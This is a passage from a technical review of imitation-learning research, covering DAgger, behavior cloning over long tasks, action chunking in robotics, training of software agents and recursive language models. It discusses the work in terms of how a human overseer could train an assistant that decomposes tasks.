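A call tree records every intermediate answer, so a person can find the step that failed and repair it. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe doing this at Ought for programs that answer questions about research papers. They started with a two-step program that selected the most relevant paragraph and then answered the question from it. A developer ran the program on papers with known answers, inspected the calls behind each wrong answer, changed the faulty step and ran it again.

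One task was to report how well participants in a medical trial had followed the treatment. The first program got 53 percent of 135 answers right. About four fifths of its errors (51) wrongly reported that the paper did not mention the subject. All 51 came from the selection step, which had picked a paragraph without the information.

Repairing that step would not have fixed all 51 answers. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs themselves, accuracy rose to 77 percent, a net gain of about 32 answers. In many of the other cases, the answering step presumably failed even with the right text. Counting only the first failure in each run therefore overstates how much a repair will help.

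The developers raised accuracy from 53 to 61 percent with a better selection method, and to 70 percent by adding examples of expert answers to the prompt. The examples helped mainly by showing the model how much detail to give.

Adding a call to discard unnecessary paragraphs lowered accuracy on this task from 61 to 54 percent, and adding a call to rewrite paragraphs more clearly had the same effect. Both calls could lose or garble information that the next step needed. On an easier task, identifying the experiments in a paper, the same additions raised accuracy from 55 to 60 and 65 percent. Each task had at most 135 answers, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

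A second task was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The first program was wrong about 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, and in each case the selection step had missed the clearest evidence. The developers replaced that step with a separate question about each paragraph and a step that combined the answers, which raised accuracy from 71 to 98 percent.

They had also built a more elaborate branch that identified the groups of patients in a trial and checked whether any received a placebo, but the records showed that it contributed almost nothing. A simple search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94 percent of the time, so the task hardly needed a language model. But the search was only 10 percent accurate at describing the placebo on 20 trials, compared with 25 percent for the original program and 65 percent for the final one.

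With new examples, the selection and answering steps developed for medical trials also raised accuracy on 100 questions about language-processing papers, from 38 to 69 percent. This suggests that the developers had found general weaknesses in the program and had not just adjusted it to a few medical papers.

Errors in combining information can remain even when a model knows all the pieces. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which a model got about 40 percent of questions wrong among those whose subquestions it could all answer correctly. It made fewer of these errors when it wrote out its reasoning, and fewer still when it asked and answered follow-up questions. A distilled assistant that knows the construction and maintenance costs of two designs may therefore still fail to compare them in a single call.

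Reppert and colleagues' approach may use an overseer's time more efficiently than labeling nodes at random. When most errors come from one type of step, adding a few examples or redesigning that step may help more than thousands of labels on other steps. But the developers always had the correct answer, so they knew which runs had failed before looking for the cause. An overseer reviewing a transit plan would have to notice from the records alone that something was wrong.

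## Long-horizon behavior cloning in games, robots and software agents

Researchers have tested imitation on long chains of actions far more often than on call trees. An ideal experiment would vary task length to see whether errors grow with it, and also compare ordinary demonstrations with labels on states the learner reached itself. Most experiments do only one of these.

### Driving and platform games

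The 2011 paper that introduced DAgger includes tests on two video games. In one, a kart-racing game, a person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and the learner had to pick a steering angle from a tiny version of the screen image. With behavior cloning, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps the person drove, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After five rounds of DAgger, each collecting about one lap of data, the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

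In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck against one, and more demonstrations did not help. DAgger's later rounds included labels for that situation, and the player learned to free itself. It then covered about 3,000 units on levels roughly 4,250 units long.

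DAgger helped much less when the same researchers trained a model to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. It raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. A wrong letter probably does little harm to later guesses, because the model still gets a clear image of each letter.

Labels on the learner's own states clearly helped in the two games, but the learners were linear models, which probably could not represent the behavior of a person or a planner with hidden information. Theory predicts that interaction helps a lot in that case. The learners also trained with older loss functions, and Foster and colleagues point out that comparisons like these typically did not test the effect of the loss function separately. Some of the apparent advantage of interaction may therefore come from a poor choice of loss for behavior cloning.

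### Varying the length of the task

Foster and colleagues also tested their prediction that, under the right conditions, the loss from behavior cloning does not depend on the length of the task. They recorded a neural network doing a task and trained a fresh network of the same design on the recordings, so the learner could represent the demonstrator exactly. They scaled the rewards so that the possible total did not grow with the number of steps. In the walking and shooting tasks, they varied the length from 50 to 500 steps.

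| Task | Loss as the task got longer, with the same number of demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Make a simulated figure walk | About the same |
| Play Beamrider, an Atari shooting game | The same or slightly lower |
| Steer a car around obstacles on a grid | Slightly higher |
| Complete a string of nested brackets | Higher |

Longer demonstrations of walking or shooting contain more examples of the same skill, which may explain the improvement in Beamrider. The bracket task gets harder as it gets longer, because the learner has to close every open bracket in the right order. Foster and colleagues used the size of the demonstrator network's weights as a rough measure of complexity. This measure grew considerably with length for brackets and much less for the car. This is consistent with the theorem, since a more complex demonstrator is harder to imitate with the same number of demonstrations.

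The bracket task is the closest of the four to task decomposition. A call tree that runs one call at a time has the same structure, because each call opens a bracket when it begins and closes it when it returns. A model that keeps the whole tree in one context has to track which calls are still open, and this gets harder as the tree grows. If every call has its own context, ordinary software tracks the open calls instead. The model's task is then more like walking, which uses the same skill repeatedly.

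The experiments provide less support for the importance of log loss. Square loss did about as well in the walking and car tasks. In Beamrider, a network trained with square loss failed to learn even from 500 demonstrations, but the researchers suspected numerical problems or poor training settings. Their theory gives one reason the choice of loss might not matter. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner reproduces every demonstrated action exactly, counting disagreements gives the same guarantee as log loss. If training stops slightly short of a perfect fit, only the guarantee for counting disagreements multiplies the remaining error by the length of the task.

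Log loss did have a practical advantage in the walking task, because log loss on unseen demonstrations closely tracked the reward the learner later earned, whereas some policies with nearly equal square loss earned very different rewards. Designers of a decomposing assistant could therefore use log loss on unseen demonstrations as a quick early check, at least if they had complete demonstrations.

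These experiments show that errors need not grow with length when the learner can match its demonstrator. They did not include DAgger, so they do not show whether interactive training would have done better.

### Robots and demonstrators who act on memory

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests two explanations for why action chunking, or carrying out several actions before looking again, helps robots. The first is that chunking limits compounding errors. The second is that the people whom robots imitate act on memory. For example, a person who has lined up a part may pause before inserting it, but a robot that sees only the last two camera frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing, so it may never move on.

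In Zeng and colleagues' main test, a simulated robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into a table top and screws it in. They wrote two programs to demonstrate the task. One based each movement only on the current and previous states. The other paused for up to 16 steps, followed hidden plans that it fixed at the start of each run, and sometimes repeated the movements that lined up the leg. A person also gave demonstrations by remote control. The learner predicted 15 actions at a time and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation.

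The robot did best looking again after every action when it had learned from the memoryless demonstrator, but it did best carrying out several actions between looks when it had learned from the person or the program that used memory. The same difference between human and memoryless demonstrators appeared in three other simulated tasks. When robots that had learned from people looked again too often, they typically either hovered over a part, lining it up repeatedly without ever picking it up, or switched back and forth between two reasonable movements.

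Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding errors directly. If such errors were the main reason to carry out several actions at a time, reducing them should make doing so less useful.

They first varied the number of demonstrations between 100 and 1,000, since more demonstrations cover more of the states a robot might drift into. Compounding errors mattered most at 100 demonstrations, where even a robot that learned from the memoryless program did best by carrying out four actions at a time. From 200 demonstrations upward, adding more only slightly favored looking more often.

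They also ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger, on robots trained with 200 demonstrations. In each round, a person examined failed runs and marked where the demonstrator should have stepped in. The researchers reset the simulation to those moments, recorded 40 corrections and trained the robot further on them. The number of actions per look that worked best fell slightly with the memoryless demonstrator and did not noticeably change with the demonstrator that used memory.

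The corrections fixed many simple failures, such as missed insertions and screwing errors. But they did not stop the robots from hovering or lining up the leg over and over, because the corrections contained the same unexplained pauses and repetitions as the original demonstrations. The experiment is only indirect evidence about how errors grow, since it measured the best number of actions to take after each observation and did not vary the length of the task.

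The robot did better when it could see more of the past. When the researchers trained it on 200 human demonstrations and showed it the last 16 or 20 frames, it did best by carrying out only one or two actions at a time. They also tested two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. When the robot saw eight frames instead of two, its best success rate rose from 75 to 90 percent on the pill task and from 80 to 85 percent on the bag task, and the best number of actions per look fell from eight to two. There were only 20 trials per setting, so the improvements could be due to chance, but the shift toward looking more often also appeared in the simulations.

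An assistant that sees only its own command faces the same difficulty when its overseer draws on an old tram project. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that labels on the assistant's own commands would correct many plain mistakes but not remove this difficulty. Including the relevant memory in the command would help more. But too much history makes the inputs more varied and harder to cover with demonstrations. On both real robot tasks, the best success rate fell to 75 percent when the robot saw 12 frames.

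### Predicting several actions at once

Other experiments give compounding errors a larger role. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed that long enough action chunks keep a learned policy stable, provided that the system stays stable while the robot acts without new observations. They also found that noise injection, as in DART, teaches the learner to correct the deviations most likely to grow. In one of their tests, chunking helped a robot hang up a tool even though its demonstrator had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this test used too few demonstrations. They also note that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, and that removing its failed runs can make the rest appear to depend on memory.

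*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* compares chunking with policies that choose one action at every step but base it on an earlier camera view. The success rates in percent include:

| Tasks | Current view, one action | Several actions per view | Earlier view, one action | Randomly chosen earlier view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, 90 household tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
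| Libero-10, 10 tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic, Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Acting on an earlier view partly makes up for a policy's missing memory. In one task, people paused after reaching a drawer handle and before pulling it. The current view alone doesn't show whether to wait or pull, but a policy that acts on an old enough view can reproduce the pause. This explains only part of the benefit of chunking, however. Across the 90 household tasks, how much chunking helped correlated only weakly with how much the demonstrator seemed to rely on memory.

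An earlier view also comes from a time when the robot had made fewer mistakes, so it looks more like the views in the demonstrations. The paper proves that in some smooth, predictable systems, the error of a policy that reacts to the current state can grow as 2^H over H steps. If the policy can predict the demonstrator's actions well from a state k steps earlier, the error grows at most as (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, the multiplier falls from about 10³⁰ to 2.6 × 10¹⁰. Both figures are worst cases, and no real robot could tolerate either. The same upper limit applies to chunking and to a simple delay.

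In the Robomimic tasks, using a fixed delay did worse than chunking, but choosing randomly among several delays made up most of the difference. Predictions from different views probably make somewhat different errors, as separate models in an ensemble do.

These results may be compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that compounding errors were important at 100 demonstrations and much less so from 200, since Libero provides only 50 per task. If the same is true of task decomposition, methods that limit drift will help most in projects with few overseer demonstrations.

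The idea of acting on an earlier view also suggests including the user's original question in every call of a call tree. A command eight levels down has been through up to eight rounds of imperfect splitting. The original question contains none of the errors introduced along the way, so the assistant could check a strange subcommand against it. Including the question would make each input longer.

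### Software agents that start a task and get help

Software agents are more like a decomposing assistant than robots are, because they are language models that read and write text. They search a program's files, edit them and run tests, sometimes for 80 turns. A common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automatic tests check the agent's fix.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, looked for covariate shift in multi-turn language model agents. They represented runs by a student model and an expert model as points in a numerical space, and found that the student's runs moved further from the expert's as the runs progressed. This is fairly direct evidence that drift grows with the length of a run, although a student can also differ from an expert in harmless ways.

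Their remedy was to let the student begin a task and have the expert take over after a random number of turns, up to 30. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs that passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part. Students with 7 billion parameters then solved 20.8 percent of the problems, and those with 32 billion solved 40.0 percent. Compared with training on complete expert runs, these scores are higher by a relative 14 and 13 percent, or a few percentage points.

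Lauffer and colleagues found that training the student on its own actions could make it much worse, even when they kept only successful runs. Students tended to fall into loops, such as reading a file piece by piece for dozens of turns, and a run full of nearly identical actions has a large effect on training. The researchers therefore removed runs with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Iterated amplification has a similar risk, because X learns from answers that copies of X helped to produce. Testing the final answer would not necessarily remove bad habits in the steps leading to it.

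### DAgger and on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is an alternative to DAgger for giving a language model feedback on its own attempts. It compares the student's probability for each token in an attempt with the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 5 percent, the natural logarithm of the ratio, about 2.3, is a penalty that makes the student less likely to write that token again. A token gets a bonus if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did. The average of these log-ratios over the student's attempts is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities.

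This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give it one score for a whole run. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities, which many companies do not provide for their models and a person cannot provide. DAgger needs only what the demonstrator would have written, so it suits a human overseer better.

Li and colleagues compared versions of DAgger and AggreVaTe on software agents. The students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small models from Alibaba, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. Training used 2,338 software tasks. In the DAgger version, the teacher took fewer of the turns as training went on. In the AggreVaTe version, the teacher finished runs that the student had begun. The researchers also tested behavior cloning on the teacher's successful runs, on-policy distillation, and reinforcement learning on a subset of 293 tasks.

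| Training method | 4B student, problems solved | 8B student, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe version | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger version | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These results cover the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that the researchers could run. The models are small, so the scores are useful for comparing training methods but not for measuring what current AI can do.

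DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger one, or about 17 or 18 problems each. The standard error of such a difference would be nearly 3 points if the methods had been tested on separate random samples of problems. They were tested on the same problems, so the uncertainty is probably smaller. The result is also more convincing because it holds for both students.

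The comparison with behavior cloning is a better test of whether labels on the learner's own states help. On-policy distillation, which uses only those states, gained 0.5 points over cloning for the smaller student and 2.8 for the larger one, while DAgger gained 4.4 and 6.4. One likely reason is that the teacher's turns helped early runs make progress, so the labels covered more useful situations. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20 percent of a fixed set of 100 problems with DAgger and 13 percent with on-policy distillation. The methods also use different kinds of labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the teacher's turns.

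Li and colleagues measured covariate shift by letting the smaller student attempt 100 tasks and calculating the reverse KL divergence on the text it produced. With behavior cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This pattern would be expected if demonstrations alone leave the student unprepared for the states its own actions lead to, but overfitting the demonstrations could also cause the rise. The figures are averages over whole runs, so they do not show whether divergence grew from turn to turn.

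The researchers also had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sort the failures by cause. After training with cloning or either DAgger-type method, the smaller student submitted a fix nearly every time, compared with about half the time before. Syntax or runtime errors accounted for 20.3 percent of failed submissions after cloning and 15.9 percent after DAgger. Most of the rest were simply wrong solutions. The researchers also found fewer repetitive loops with DAgger than with on-policy distillation, but that comparison covers only runs without a submission, about 7 to 10 of the 466 problems for each method.

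### When the teacher's feedback gets worse along the way

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TCOD* that on-policy distillation can fail badly on tasks with many turns. They tested it on text-based household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. On the household tasks, students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters moved further and further from their teacher during training, until they solved almost no tasks. Larger students did learn, but their divergence from the teacher started very high.

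Wang and colleagues examined two larger students turn by turn, and in both the divergence grew as the run went on. Later turns may be harder to imitate, or the student's mistakes may lead to situations in which the teacher is unsure what to do. The researchers did not separate these causes. The difference matters for an overseer because more labels help with the first problem, but unreliable labels can make the second worse.

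The remedy was to limit the number of turns early in training and raise the limit gradually. In one version, the student takes only the first few turns of a task. In the other, the teacher plays most of a run that it has already completed successfully, and the student takes over near the end. The student then starts earlier as training continues, until it does the whole task. These schedules raised success rates by up to 18 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation and cut training time by up to 32 percent. On household tasks that the teacher had failed in ten attempts, the second version beat the teacher by up to 14 points.

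*TurnOPD* (2026) also adjusts how many turns the student takes and how much each turn counts in training. It cites several earlier studies in which token-by-token feedback on long runs was unreliable. So collecting labels wherever the learner goes works only if the learner is good enough, or the runs short enough, for the teacher's advice to be useful.

### From chains to call trees

The software and household experiments relied on teacher models, which can label every turn without fatigue. If a software run takes 30 turns, labeling one run for each of Li and colleagues' 2,338 tasks requires about 70,000 labels. At 15 minutes per label, a person would need nearly nine years of full-time work. Even in the robot experiment, where a person only had to mark the right moment in failed runs, Zeng and colleagues tested just five settings because the marking took so much effort.

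An assistant that decomposes tasks would probably drift less than chains like these suggest, because a software agent's early mistakes can stay in its input for dozens of turns, while each call in a decomposition tree can start with a fresh context.

Chains are easier in another way, because observations give both the learner and the teacher a chance to notice a mistake. A software agent that makes a bad edit gets an error message, and a robot's camera shows that the table leg is not in its hole, but a wrong estimate of tram maintenance produces no such feedback.

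Wang and colleagues' method of giving the student a head start could require especially little work from the overseer in a call tree. In a chain, a teacher who handles the first half of the task does half of the steps. In the example tree, an overseer who writes the splits for the top three levels handles only 13 of the 9,841 commands. The assistant would then start from 27 well-worded commands and run a much smaller tree for each. As the assistant became more reliable, the overseer could hand over the third level, then the second, and finally the top-level command.

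## Recursive calls in current language models

The software agents that Li and colleagues trained with DAgger kept each task in one long context. A *recursive language model* instead divides its input among fresh calls, which makes it the closest working system to an assistant that runs a call tree. Researchers have tested deeper nesting of these calls. They have also trained models on recursive runs, but the demonstrator was always a program or another model rather than a person.

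### One query from split to answer

*Recursive Language Models* proposed a design in December 2025 in which software stores the user's input as a variable in a Python environment, instead of having the model read it all at once. The software gives the model the input's length, its opening and instructions for reading parts of it. The model writes code, the environment runs it, and the model receives the first part of anything the code prints. This repeats until the code sets a variable reserved for the final answer. The code can also send a prompt to another copy of the model, or to a cheaper model, and store the reply.

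The model's instructions include a worked example. The input is a set of documents about a million characters long, and the question is how many jobs the author of *The Great Gatsby* had. The code cuts the text into ten pieces and sends each to a separate call, with the question and an instruction to answer only if confident. A last call receives all ten replies and works out the total.

Splitting the text can cause an error if a cut falls in the middle of a passage about a job and leaves too little in either piece to recognize the job. The last call can also make an error when it combines the results, by counting a job twice because two pieces mention it.

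Using code changes how errors spread. A loop doesn't skip or miscopy pieces, as a model might when writing out ten commands. But it gives every call the same wording, so a badly worded command fails in every call. A loop can also create far too many calls. Qwen3-Coder, a model from Alibaba with 480 billion parameters, made thousands for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

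### Allowing deeper recursion

*Recursive Language Models* first tested maximum depths of 0 and 1, and a revision in May 2026 added depths 2 and 3. At depth 0, the model has the programming environment but cannot make subcalls. At depth 1, it can make ordinary subcalls that answer directly. At depths 2 and 3, the subcalls get their own environments and can make further calls. The experiments used Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling GPT-5's subcalls.

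| Model and maximum depth | Questions about code | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
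| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions depend on several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model has to label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to consider nearly every pair of entries.

GPT-5's overall gain between depths 1 and 3 comes entirely from OOLONG-Pairs, which has only 20 questions. On the other three tasks, its average stayed at about 70. Qwen3-Coder lost an average of 10 points on three tasks but gained 24 on BrowseComp-Plus, so its overall average fell only from 43.0 to 41.5.

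The researchers attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline to syntax errors in its code. Its runs contained many more than GPT-5's, even when the final answer was right, and at greater depths the subcalls also write code and can fail in the same way. This is plausible, but the researchers measured only the share of depth-1 runs with at least one syntax error, which does not give an error rate per step or show whether errors became more common lower in the tree. Syntax errors also do not explain the gain on BrowseComp-Plus.

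Bad splits, unlike syntax errors, don't produce a message that lets the model try again. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0 percent of the mathematics problems in the ordinary way but only 5.6 percent as a recursive model. With hints on how to split the problems, the recursive version solved 32.0 percent, which suggests that bad splits had caused many of the failures.

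In March 2026, before the revision appeared, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested depth 2 with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions.

| Recursion | DeepSeek, finding one fact | Kimi, finding one fact | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

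Depth 2 never did better than depth 1. However, DeepSeek's fall from 85 percent at depth 1 to 70 percent at depth 2 is a difference of three questions, which could easily be chance. But it got 20 questions right without recursion and 14 at depth 2, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. DeepSeek's zero on OOLONG is misleading because the model found answers but did not give them in the required format. The OOLONG texts had at most 65,536 tokens, and Kimi did best by reading them in one call.

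Recursion had a much clearer effect on speed. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a fact without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

Wang describes three types of failure. Asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from memory. A subcall that received the question without the text might well answer this way. Kimi sometimes returned the code for printing an answer instead of the answer, at both depth 1 and depth 2. DeepSeek also spent over 12 minutes on a question about how common a label was, writing out every step and rechecking answers it already had.

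A newer model also did badly when told to recurse without practice. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B chains of four tasks. When they added a hint to leave the remaining tasks to a recursive call, the share of chains it completed fell from 19.3 to 12.4 percent. They used GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, only as a reference at depth 1, so their results do not show whether leading models now benefit from greater depth.

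### Copying a larger model's runs

*Recursive Language Models* also includes a small training experiment. Qwen3-Coder attempted 750 reading tasks three times each, with the much smaller Qwen3-8B answering its subcalls. The researchers discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, leaving 1,072. They then trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the code that Qwen3-Coder wrote at each turn. Qwen3-8B's scores as a recursive model on the four test tasks rose by a median of 28 percent, although the training tasks were unrelated to the test tasks.

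This is behavior cloning, but as in Christiano and colleagues' loop, the demonstrator saw real answers from the student's own starting model and had to deal with that model's mistakes. Qwen3-Coder still wrote all the code and subcommands, so the student never practiced recovering from a bad split of its own.

The demonstrator misused the instruction for submitting an answer in 16 percent of turns and the one for submitting a stored variable in 13 percent. These mistakes hurt the student's performance until the researchers corrected them with a program, which was possible because the mistakes followed a few simple patterns.

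### Depth compared with one long chain

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* gives a theoretical reason to allow deep recursion. Only the current call has to fit in the model's context, because software can store the waiting calls elsewhere. If calls can nest without limit, a model with a context of S tokens can carry out computations whose length grows exponentially with S. With a fixed limit on depth, recursion is no more powerful than using a single context and regularly replacing its contents with a summary. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider depth 1 as expressive as greater depths for recursive language models, presumably because the programming environment can hold results outside any context.

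The theorem assumes that every call is correct. If any mistake ruins the answer, a computation of 2²⁰ steps needs an error rate per step, ε, of about one in ten million for a 90 percent chance of success. A model can therefore use this extra power only if its steps are almost perfect or if something corrects its errors, as voting did in the million-step Towers of Hanoi run.

The 4 × 4 Go experiment in the same paper fairly compares recursive calls with a long chain. The researchers trained three copies of one small network on an exact solver's searches. The first copy wrote the whole search in a single context, the second could erase finished work and keep summaries, and the third made recursive calls.

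| Method | Whole search right, positions like those in training | Whole search right, longer searches | Longest context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| One context with summaries | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

Recursion helped most on searches longer than any in training, but its accuracy on them was still far lower than on shorter ones. It is impossible to tell from these scores whether ε rose or there were just more steps to get right. At a constant ε, accuracy would fall from 91.8 to 38.5 percent if the searches were about 11 times as long.

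The other experiment used logic puzzles in which the task was to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to imitate a program that tries a value for one variable, calls itself on the rest, and backtracks if that fails. It correctly answered 98 percent of easy puzzles and 95 percent of medium ones. On hard puzzles, which had more conditions than any in training, it scored 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper compares these scores with those of larger models that had no such training, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of recursion.

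In these puzzles, s depends on the type of mistake. If a call wrongly reports a solution, every call above it accepts the report, so s is 1. If a call wrongly reports that there is no solution, its parent tries the opposite value and may still find a solution.

### Why hiding the rest of the problem can help

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model learns better when each call is given only its own subproblem. The tasks were expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit kept at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two copies of a small network were trained on the same runs, which were generated by a program. One copy was given everything written so far, and the other was given only the current subproblem and the answers returned to it.

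With enough examples, both networks were almost perfect on new problems like those in training. On problems with longer runs, the network that saw everything soon did no better than guessing.

| Length of run, relative to the longest in training | Saw the whole run | Saw only the current subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
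| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Yang and colleagues explain this by saying that learners tend to prefer the simplest rule that fits the data, and text from the rest of the run can make a shortcut simpler than the real calculation. To test this, they made a number deep in each training run equal the final answer, then broke the connection. The network given the whole run copied that number 92.7 percent of the time and was right 7.0 percent of the time. The network given only the subproblem was right 87.3 percent of the time. Across six such tests, accuracy was between 0.3 and 14.7 percent with the whole run visible, and between 86.0 and 99.7 percent with only the subproblem visible.

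They also prove that if a model's answers depend only on the current subproblem, and it handled that subproblem correctly in training, it will do so wherever the subproblem appears. The proof does not cover new subproblems. In the longest runs, some subproblems were longer than any in training, and accuracy fell.

Covariate shift in a call tree can come from unfamiliar commands or from unfamiliar text around them. Isolation removes the surrounding text, and in this arithmetic the model's mistakes rarely create unfamiliar commands. If a call returns 3 instead of 6, its parent gets an ordinary sum with a wrong number, so the result is wrong but ε does not rise. However, a maintenance request that names no transit design is itself unfamiliar, and isolation hides the parent command that contains the name.

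The logic-puzzle experiment avoided this by giving every call the original puzzle along with its subtask. The shortcut tests suggest that including the puzzle has a drawback, since any extra text gives the model more irrelevant patterns to rely on.

### Practice on short and synthetic tasks

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea of familiar subproblems to larger models. They first trained Qwen3-30B, an older and weaker model than Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks. The model learned from its own runs, without demonstrations, and the reward depended on the final result. The researchers trained only the top-level call, so the subcalls relied on what the model could already do.

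On versions of the tasks 2 to 64 times as long, the recursive model's average score rose from 0.22 to 0.68. With the programming environment but no subcalls, the average rose from 0.11 to 0.39, so code alone accounts for a good part of the improvement. Without code or subcalls, it rose only from 0.20 to 0.24.

The researchers also checked the subcalls in OOLONG, where the correct label for each entry is known, and found them about as accurate in long tasks as in short ones. This is direct evidence that ε can stay steady on commands the model writes itself, at least when a longer task only adds more commands of the same kind.

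The skill transferred less well to tasks that had to be split up differently. On eight harder benchmarks, the same kind of training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average only from 46.1 to 48.5.

For those benchmarks, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, design the training tasks. Given sample tasks and some of the untrained model's runs, it worked out a program for splitting each kind of task and built synthetic tasks that the program would solve. A recursive model then solved the synthetic tasks with the program as a hint. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B mainly on 8,015 top-level runs that passed automatic checks and called the result RLM-27B. Its average score was 58.5, and it used subcalls in 97 percent of runs, up from 43 percent before training.

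In three of the eight synthetic environments, software returned prepared answers to the subcalls instead of running a model, which reduced the compute needed for training. In the document-search environment, the software also ignored every document after the eighth in a command and gave a wrong judgment 3 to 13 percent of the time. The model making the top-level call was therefore trained with some faulty subcall answers, which is a form of noise injection.

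Qwen3.8-27B was also trained on the synthetic tasks by reinforcement learning, using its own runs without hints. This version averaged 52.9. It scored higher than RLM-27B on four benchmarks and lower on the other four, so the higher average for imitation comes from large gains on a few tasks.

### Chains of real tasks

To test recursion itself, Zhang and colleagues took 87 benchmark tasks that RLM-27B nearly always solved and joined them into random chains of four. The model had two attempts at each task and had to answer correctly to reach the next. They also trained models on synthetic examples of solving one task and passing the rest to a recursive call, which starts with a fresh context.

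| Model | Chains completed, no recursion training | With a hint to recurse | After recursion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

Recursion training helped only the model that could already solve the individual tasks. Handing off the remaining tasks adds a step that can fail, and a fresh context helps little if the model would fail the next task anyway.

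If every task in a chain carries the same risk of failure, a model that completes 55.2 percent of chains without recursion fails about 14 percent of the tasks it reaches. With recursion, it completes 77.5 percent of chains and fails about 6 percent of the tasks it reaches. At those rates, it would finish 5 percent of 20-task chains without recursion and 28 percent with it.

RLM-27B's failures seem to have come later in the chains than a constant risk of failure per task would predict. At a constant risk, a model that completed 55.2 percent of chains, as RLM-27B did, would solve about 70 percent of all the tasks in them, but RLM-27B solved 74.5 percent. Later failures would be expected if earlier work in the context makes later tasks harder. After recursion training, the result was 84.4 percent, close to the 85.5 percent that a constant risk predicts. However, the untrained Qwen3.8-27B also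 came close to the constant-risk prediction without using recursion.

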